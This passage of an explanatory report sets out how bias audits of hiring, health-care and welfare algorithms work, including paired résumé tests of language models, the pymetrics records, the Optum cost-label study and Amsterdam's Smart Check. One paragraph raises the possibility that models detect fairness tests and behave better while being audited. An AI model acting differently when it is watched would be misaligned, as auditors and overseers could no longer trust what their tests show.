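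Studies from 2026 cover more and newer models. Gao and colleagues based their study on a field experiment with large US employers. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, stated each candidate's group instead of hinting at it with a name. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had models choose between two candidates and varied the candidates' age as well as their race and gender. Vohra and Ravikiran tested lending and medical triage as well as hiring. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked models to estimate salaries.

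| Audit | Models | Request | Test material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Match résumés to a job description | 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions | White names favoured in 85% of tests, male names in 52% |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 | Rate from 1 to 5 | 801 applications, 8 versions each | Women and minority candidates generally rated slightly higher |
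| Karvonen and Marks | 3 leading commercial models and 4 open ones | Interview, yes or no | 111 IT résumés in the realistic tests | Almost no gap with simple prompts, up to 12 points for Black and female candidates with realistic ones |
| Wang and colleagues | 29, of which 20 had further training after the initial stage | Hiring decision | Profiles for 177 occupations | In the 20, women chosen 13% more often, Black candidates 8% more, disabled candidates 6% less |
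| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | Phone screen, yes or no | 24,024 pairs per model | 2.1 points for White names in the 2023 model, 0 to 3 points for Black names in later ones |
| Bone and colleagues | 10 open models, before and after further training | Choose one of two candidates | 760 basic prompts, 8 versions each | Further training lowered the callback rate for older applicants by 3.6 points |
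| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | Rate, accept or rank | 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and triage | None of 36 planned comparisons significant after correction |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 older models | Estimate a salary | 2,484 résumés, 12 versions each | Male versions 1.0% to 2.8% higher |

The results in the last column use different units. Wilson and Caliskan's 85% is the share of tests in which White names had a statistically significant advantage, and does not measure how large the advantage was. Wang and colleagues' 13% is a relative difference, so if employers using the model picked 50% of the men, they would pick about 56% of equally qualified women.

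In most of the hiring tests on models since 2024, women and Black candidates did slightly better than equally qualified men and White candidates, or there was no clear difference. In past field experiments with human employers, by contrast, equally qualified Black candidates received 32% fewer positive replies than White ones, according to Wang and colleagues. But in the model tests, disabled and older candidates did worse, and all five models in the salary study gave higher estimates for men. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also used randomized identities. In the team's later results, from about 361,000 invented résumés, models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage that an average for all Black candidates could conceal, according to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*.

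### Why the results point in different directions

Three of these audits tested GPT-3.5. The model gave women and minority candidates slightly higher ratings in Gaebler and colleagues' test, but it favoured White candidates by 2.1 points and men by 1.9 in Gao and colleagues' test. In the salary study, it gave higher estimates for men. The first two teams used different versions of the model, but their tasks, jobs and names also differed, so we can't tell from these results alone which difference mattered. Experiments that vary one thing at a time are more useful for finding that out.

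An audit's result can depend on the task the model is given. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. They did find that a candidate gained about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four by being first on the list. This effect was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the data were not sufficient to establish that it was really larger. If an auditor always lists one group first, the effect of position will look like bias.

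Keita and colleagues gave their invented male and female candidates different descriptions as well as different names. One candidate was Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male version was Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead". A recruiter might reasonably pay a technical lead more, whatever the person's sex, so the team swapped the descriptions between the men and the women on 300 résumés. The male descriptions raised the pay estimate in every model they tested. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap between men and women. The rest came from the descriptions, so the full gap overstates how much these models respond to gender alone.

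The wording of the job advertisement can matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2026 study of six models, models playing Black job seekers showed the least interest in jobs whose advertisements used subtly exclusionary language. Rewording the auditor's instructions made less difference in the hiring tests. Gaebler and colleagues rewrote their prompt four times by translating it into another language and back, and the results for GPT-3.5 stayed much the same.

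Whether an audit finds bias can depend on how realistic its prompts are. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias with short, generic prompts. When they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, three leading commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points, and the gap in one open model rose from 2 to 11 points. Removing the description's passages on diversity made little difference. Telling the models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts and mostly turned reasoning off, so their failure to find bias does not contradict these results.

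Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of web text as the Black men's names, roughly in line with the US population. When they used equally common names instead, the preference for White names reversed: Black names had an advantage in 52% of tests and White names in 22%. The original result may describe what happens to typical applicants, but it was probably in part a preference for common names.

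A model also has to detect the signal. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to identify the invented candidates' race and gender, and the share of answers that matched the intended identity was usually above 90%. In the salary study, models identified most groups almost perfectly but identified White candidates as White in only 8% of cases. In most of the remaining cases, they answered that they could not tell. A small racial gap in that study may partly reflect a weak signal.

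Including a version of a candidate's application with no name can reveal effects that comparing two groups would miss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a model that rated one unqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name.

An audit's result can depend on the model version. Gao and colleagues used the same prompt for all 14 models, so its wording cannot explain differences between versions. In OpenAI's models, the racial gap was 2.1 points in favour of White names in 2023 and 0.6 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and there was no clear gap in 2026. The researchers conclude that hiring bias has reversed since 2023, but only one of their models dates from that year.

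Post-training, the later stages of a language model's training, uses examples and feedback to make the model follow instructions and behave acceptably. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suspected that post-training had caused the preference for women and minority candidates. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing ten models before and after post-training. The advantage for women grew by 396%, from about 3% to about 13%, and the disadvantage for disabled candidates more than doubled.

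That is good evidence that post-training contributes to these biases, but it does not mean that the earlier versions were better at hiring. Their choices barely depended on qualifications either, and a model that picks nearly at random will usually show little bias. Bone and colleagues also found that post-training made models better at choosing suitable candidates. But it made different models' choices more alike, so the share of applicants whom they consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. For the Olmo models, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, the team traced the growing bias against older applicants to the stage in which models are trained on example answers. Auditors cannot do this for most commercial models, because companies release only the finished product.

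### Gender Shades and what companies changed

Companies also change their systems in response to audits. The best-known example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (the Chinese maker of Face++) that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. This is a different task from the face matching that police use. Because existing collections of photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, the researchers gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

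All three services had error rates below 1% on lighter-skinned men and did worst on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing*, a 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, used the same photographs and added two companies.

| Service | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
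| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, collected more photographs across skin tones, ages and genders, and improved the classifier. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its gender classification feature.

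The audit probably prompted much of the improvement, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos cannot prove it, because nobody had measured their earlier error rates on these photographs. The follow-up also does not show whether the improvement was as large on other photographs.

*Gender Shades* used photographs of different people, so it was not a paired test, and lighting, hairstyle or make-up might have explained part of the gap. The researchers checked this by looking only at the South African portraits, which were more alike in quality, and found the same pattern. They established that the services made more mistakes on darker-skinned women, but could not confirm why without seeing the training data.

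### Do artificial tests reflect real use?

Critics object that the inputs in outside tests do not resemble those a system handles in practice. Employers do not receive the same résumé from eight people, and real men and women differ in more than their names. The usual reply is that this artificiality isolates the effect. If the supermarket's model scores real women lower, the cause could be their sex or differences in their experience. A paired test keeps experience the same, so it cannot explain a difference in scores.

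Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different things. Only the difference within a pair has to be artificial, and the rest can be as realistic as the auditor likes. Gaebler and colleagues used real applications, including transcripts of video interviews, and Gao and colleagues used real job postings. An employer could go further and run a paired test with its own prompt and past applications. The results with Meta's description suggest that this is worth doing, because tests with only the generic prompts would have found no bias in those models.

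More troubling, models may behave better because they recognize the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models several identical applications under different names and then asked what the request had been for. The models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and they had ranked all the candidates equally. They also ranked candidates equally when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. In a disguised version, where the applications differed in quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time and still showed no clear preference by race. This result is reassuring about these models with these short prompts, but not about models in general.

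Most of the résumé audits tested general-purpose models with prompts that researchers wrote, not the products that employers buy. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan knew of no external audit of race or gender bias in AI résumé-screening tools, which are mostly closed to outsiders. Nobody can estimate from these results how common such bias is in hiring without knowing which models and prompts employers use, and on how many applicants.

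The effect on applicants also depends on where an employer sets the cut-off. When GPT-3.5 rated the real Texas applicants, it gave the top rating of 5 to a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than of White applicants. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants did better, although the sample was too small for precise figures. These gaps could reflect differences in qualifications as well as bias. Finding out what then happens to real applicants requires the employer's own records.

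## What do a system's own records reveal that outside tests miss?

A paired test compares applications that differ in one detail, such as the name on a résumé. The hiring vendor pymetrics screens people with online games, and its models never receive a name, sex or race, so swapping Anna Reed for Mark Reed would not change their output. The models could still be biased if, for example, Black and White applicants tend to play the games differently. To find out, an auditor needs records of real applicants' scores from the vendor or its clients.

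In 2026, researchers used a system's own records to find racial gaps at pymetrics that earlier audits had missed. In a 2019 study of US health care, researchers used a hospital's records to work out why an algorithm was biased.

### How pymetrics screens applicants

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games, which pymetrics uses to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and trust. For each job, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The label is therefore roughly whether someone resembles the employees this employer chose as examples, which may differ from whether they would do the job well.

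The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, pymetrics does not recommend 41.8% of applicants. Each position attracts about 2,400 applications on average, so employers are unlikely to look at those it does not recommend.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed records from the vendor Pymetrics from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics shared the data voluntarily. Under the contract, it had 30 days to review any publication and could demand the removal of confidential information, but it could not edit or veto the findings.

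Earlier auditors had worked more closely with pymetrics. In 2020, a team led by Christo Wilson carried out a "cooperative audit" in which company staff helped with the code, according to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025). Pymetrics paid for the study. The team inspected seven models and concluded that the company had passed, with some qualifications.

### How pooled figures hide gaps

Pymetrics had also published its own analysis, which pooled applications for all positions and found no impact ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled the records. Pymetrics had recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), an audit for New York City's hiring law, pooled applications from 2022 and reported a ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants and an overall verdict of "pass". Pymetrics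 ran the tests itself, and BABL AI reviewed its methods and documents.

A pooled figure can hide large gaps at individual jobs, as in this invented example.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled rates are equal, at 45%, but Black applicants had half the chance that White applicants had for job 1 and twice the chance for job 2.

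Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratios separately for each position because US guidelines assess hiring job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
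|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Differences by sex were much rarer. The team found adverse impact on women at 17 positions and on men at one.

Of Black applicants' applications, 25.87% went to positions with adverse impact. *Study Finds Racial Bias in AI Hiring Algorithms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, misstates this as more than 25% of Black applicants having "faced adverse outcomes". A larger share of Black applicants, 30.70%, applied to at least one such position, but pymetrics recommended many of them anyway.

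The shortfall in recommendations is a better guide to how many people lost out. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for the 82 positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications, or 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or 3.75%.

To explain why these gaps disappeared in the pooled figures, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. But large gaps in opposite directions probably don't account for much of the masking, because only four positions showed adverse impact on White applicants.

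It seems more likely that positions with small gaps diluted the large gaps elsewhere. If the employer also selects 60 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White applicants for each of three other jobs, the selection rates across all four jobs are 52.5% for Black applicants and 60% for White applicants. The pooled ratio is 0.875, which would not draw scrutiny, although the ratio at job 1 is still 0.5.

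Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap where no job treats the groups differently. Suppose an easy job accepts 80% of all applicants and a hard one accepts 20%. If half of the White applicants but only a fifth of the Black applicants apply for the easy job, the pooled acceptance rates are 50% for White applicants and 32% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.64. An auditor who saw only the pooled figure might blame the model for a gap caused by where people applied.

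### Separating real gaps from chance

To rule out gaps that could be due to chance, Bommasani and colleagues used a z-test, which compares the gap between two selection rates with the random variation one would expect:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the highest selection rate of any group, and s₂ is the rate of the group being compared with it. The numbers of applicants in the two groups are n₁ and n₂, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A gap is significant if z is at least 1.96.

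For job 1 in the invented example, z is 0.30 ÷ 0.070, or about 4.3. If only ten people from each group had applied and the employer had selected three Black and six White applicants, the ratio would still be 0.5. But z would be only 1.3, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Running hundreds of tests creates another problem. If an auditor runs 772 tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 39 will look significant even if there are no real gaps. The researchers dealt with this by using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit:

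limit = 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests

With 772 tests, the limit is about 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and about 0.006 for the hundredth smallest. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms.

The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82, or from 17.6% to 10.62% of the positions tested. The higher figure may still matter legally, because a regulator can investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others.

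The test is also better at detecting gaps at positions with many applicants. The 82 positions averaged about 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with fewer than 170 at the other positions tested. This may partly explain why a tenth of the positions account for a quarter of the applications. Some positions with fewer applicants may have gaps that the test could not detect.

About 60% of applicants have no race on record, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing answers, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, because the data leave out both affected people and affected positions. That expectation is reasonable for totals, such as the number of applications to affected positions. But the percentages could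 be too high or too low, because employers that let pymetrics ask about race may differ from those that do not.

It is also unclear how many of these positions US law covers. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and 54% gave no country. For jobs elsewhere, the 0.8 threshold can be used to compare groups but has no legal force. The US racial categories may also fit those applicants poorly.

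### Rejection by every employer

An outside test of one employer's system cannot show whether the same person gets rejected everywhere. Pymetrics keeps applicants' game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so someone who applies to two of its clients in that time is judged on the same results. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one employer used, so an applicant to two of those employers could receive the same score from both. Few people applied to different employers that used the same model, but different models also rely on many of the same games.

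Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them. For the 522 people who applied to ten positions, the figure was 4%, or about 20 people. If every position independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, the expected shares would be much lower:

- four positions: 0.418⁴ ≈ 3%
- ten positions: 0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.02%

The researchers made a more precise version of this comparison, using the actual rejection rates at the positions each person applied to. They found more repeated rejection than chance would produce, however many applications people had made.

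They then looked for the same pattern in an earlier field experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The researchers treated applications with the same name and other key characteristics as coming from one person. The rate of repeated rejection was close to the rate expected if the companies had decided independently. They suggest that the extra repeated rejection at pymetrics may come from having one vendor screen everyone.

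The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. If some people are poorly suited to all the jobs they apply for, ten recruiters working independently may all turn them down. Repeated rejection would then be more common than expected by chance, even without a shared algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding. Having several unrelated vendors screen the same real applicants would be more informative.

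The researchers checked whether any applicants would be rejected by every model. A model always gives the same score for the same game results, so pymetrics could calculate how applicants would have scored for jobs they never applied for. It ran 495 models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants and got usable results for 939. Each of the 939 received at least 52 recommendations.

Real applicants don't apply for 495 jobs, so the researchers also simulated people who applied only to positions similar to their real choices. These simulated applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%. They would have needed only ten if the models had made independent decisions.

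The records cannot show how common this is across a whole job search. About 84% of the people in the data applied to only one position through pymetrics, and most of them probably also applied elsewhere. The recommendations are also not final decisions, and the researchers did not see whom employers hired.

### What the pymetrics records leave unexplained

The records show that pymetrics' recommendations differed by race for some positions, even though the models did not use race. They do not show which features of the games produced the gaps. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone living in poverty may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a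 meal. Bana also suspected that the employees used as training examples were not very diverse. The study did not test either explanation.

The study also does not show whether people with higher scores do the job better. If they do, an employer might be able to justify the procedure in court, although a less discriminatory alternative could still exist. If they do not, the model excludes people for no good reason. Bana advises employers to let a random group of applicants skip the screening stage and see how they do. The supermarket in the earlier examples could hire some of the applicants its model rejected and compare their work with that of the applicants it recommended.

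The results may not apply to other kinds of screening, such as résumé models. They also may not apply to pymetrics today, since the data end in 2022. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Cost as a label for medical need

The cause of a bias is easier to identify when the records include what later happened to people. US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so many health systems use an algorithm to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

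Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* in 2019. They obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 from a large academic hospital, and contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. An inside audit therefore does not always require the vendor's cooperation, because a customer may hold the necessary records.

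The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medication and costs but not race. It was supposed to identify patients with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict the total cost of each patient's care in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

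Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score reflected medical need equally well in both groups, these patients should have been equally sick. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than White patients, who had 3.8. Test results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

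An auditor who looked only at costs would have missed this bias, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 a year, and White patients with a median score cost $4,995.

The two results are compatible because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. For example, if each condition led to $2,000 of spending for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient, an algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would give the same score to a White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four, because care for each would cost $6,000.

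All of the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. Earlier research suggests that distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients also contribute to the lower spending. The study did not separate these causes, so it explains how lower spending led to biased scores but not exactly why spending was lower.

### Same patients, different labels

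To test whether the label was responsible, the researchers trained three new models in the same way and on the same hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted active chronic conditions. They trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients with the top 3% of scores from each model.

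| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Everything else stayed the same, as in the retraining experiments on image and language models, so the label must have caused the difference. The pymetrics records contain no such evidence of a mechanism.

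The patients chosen by the third model accounted for more of the chronic illness but less of the spending. Which label is better depends partly on whether the programme is meant to help the sickest patients or to save money. The researchers point out that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so a forecast of total cost is a questionable choice even for saving money.

A more widely quoted figure from the study comes from a simulation, in which removing the bias raised the Black share of patients whom the hospital automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. They knew how sick each patient had turned out to be, but a real model has to predict this from the previous year's data. The model trained on chronic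 conditions reached 26.7%, which is a more realistic guide to what changing the label alone could achieve at this hospital.

The records also show that doctors' review did little to reduce the bias in the scores at this hospital. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random among those with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and the researchers' test found no significant difference between the two. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions among those with similar scores would have raised it to 26.9%.

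### What happened after the health-care study

The study did not name the algorithm, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted. News reports identified it as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group's Optum. Within days of the study's publication, New York regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm or show that there was no problem, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

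Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems choose patients using much more than cost data. That is a fair point about the tool's use in general, since other hospitals may have relied on it less. But the hospital in the study also combined the scores with doctors' judgement, and the patients it enrolled differed little from those it would have chosen using the scores alone.

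When the researchers contacted the manufacturer with their results, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the rest of the model the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test during development, and the researchers hoped that later versions of the product would include such a change. The result does not show what happened to patients afterward.

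Later researchers have returned to the case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* looked at how the choice of risk factors, as well as the choice of label, affects which patients an algorithm picks. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, researchers tested a way to compare possible labels before choosing one. Their measure differed clearly between high-risk Black and White patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. This supports the original explanation and suggests that developers could catch some badly chosen labels early.

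Other products may well have the same problem. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health-care algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. The size of the bias in each product would depend on the patients, the other inputs and how hospitals use the scores. Few studies have measured such effects. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review for the US government, found only 58 articles that met its criteria among 11,500 search results.

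## Does bias measured before launch stay the same in use?

The pymetrics and hospital audits used records from systems that had been running for years. An organization deciding whether to launch a new system has only test results, and the applicants, staff and mix of cases may change after launch. Amsterdam measured and corrected the bias in a welfare model, then found bias in the opposite direction when the model screened real applicants.

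Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that had already examined welfare algorithms elsewhere in Europe, spent eight months testing the model with the city's help.

### How the city built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes doubtful applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more problems.

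The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes.

The training labels recorded whether each application had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective, so the model could learn any prejudice the caseworkers had. The training data also differed from the ordinary caseload. More than half of the examples were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the city's welfare population.

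### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports obtained the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

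The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last shows a bias against Dutch applicants, because the model's flags were wrong more often for them.

The city chose to equalize the false positive share, so that needless investigations would affect every group equally. It argued that the false discovery rate is mainly about efficiency. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. But among people whose applications needed no investigation, it was 70% more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants.

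The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

Unusually, the city ran the same check on its caseworkers. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

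### When fairness measures have to conflict

As in the supermarket example, the measures disagree because the two groups differed in the thing being predicted, here the share of applications that merited investigation, at least according to the city's labels. The published figures imply that these shares were about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. If we call this share p, the following equation always holds within a group:

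false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)] × detection rate

The detection rate is the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model flags. For non-Dutch applicants, the equation gives 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44%. For Dutch applicants, it gives 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26%.

If p differs between two groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless the model flags nobody wrongly or misses every case. The city could in principle have given both groups the Dutch applicants' false positive and false discovery rates, but the model would then have caught about 27% of the investigation-worthy applications from non-Dutch applicants and 44% of those from Dutch applicants.

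The city's chosen measure conflicts with the false positive rate for a similar reason. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. Because 40% of non-Dutch applications and 53% of Dutch applications needed no investigation, the false positive rate would be about 37% (15 ÷ 40) for non-Dutch applicants and about 28% (15 ÷ 53) for Dutch applicants. The burden would be equal by the city's measure, but a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still be more likely to be flagged.

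The equation rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The labels may also be wrong. If caseworkers had labelled non-Dutch applications too harshly, the true difference in p would be smaller than 60% against 47%, and the conflict between the measures would be smaller too.

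### How reweighting worked

To correct the bias, the city made some training examples count more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the formula for a widely used version of this method:

weight = (group's share of all examples × label's share of all examples) ÷ share of examples with both that group and that label

The invented data below contain 1,000 past investigations, half of them of people with a Western nationality.

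| Nationality and label | Examples | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

Before weighting, 60% of the non-Western examples are investigation-worthy, compared with 40% of the Western ones. After weighting, 50% of each group is, so a model is less likely to associate signs of a non-Western nationality with being investigation-worthy. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four groups in the same directions.

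The method worked in testing. The false positive share became almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared too. The city had not tried to correct other biases, and the model still wrongly flagged men about as often as before. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap also widened.

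Reweighting trains the model as though both groups deserved investigation equally often, without correcting any labels. This helps if the recorded difference comes from prejudiced caseworkers. If the difference is real, the model will underestimate the risk in one group and overestimate it in the other.

Ionescu and colleagues simulated the second situation, using data in which every label was correct. In one set of simulations, a minority group made up 20% of the population and had a condition more often than the majority. Reweighting caused the model to miss 36.8% of the minority's cases, up from 30.7%. This increase accounted for about three quarters of the apparent improvement in equality between the groups. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

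In medicine, the researchers' main concern, a missed case is harmful because a sick person goes without care. In Amsterdam, a missed case meant that an applicant avoided an investigation. The simulated models were also given each person's group, whereas nationality could affect Smart Check only through other information. The researchers warn that reweighting may have different effects in that situation.

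In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), the city wrote before the pilot that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness for, say, women with a migration background.

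### What happened in the pilot

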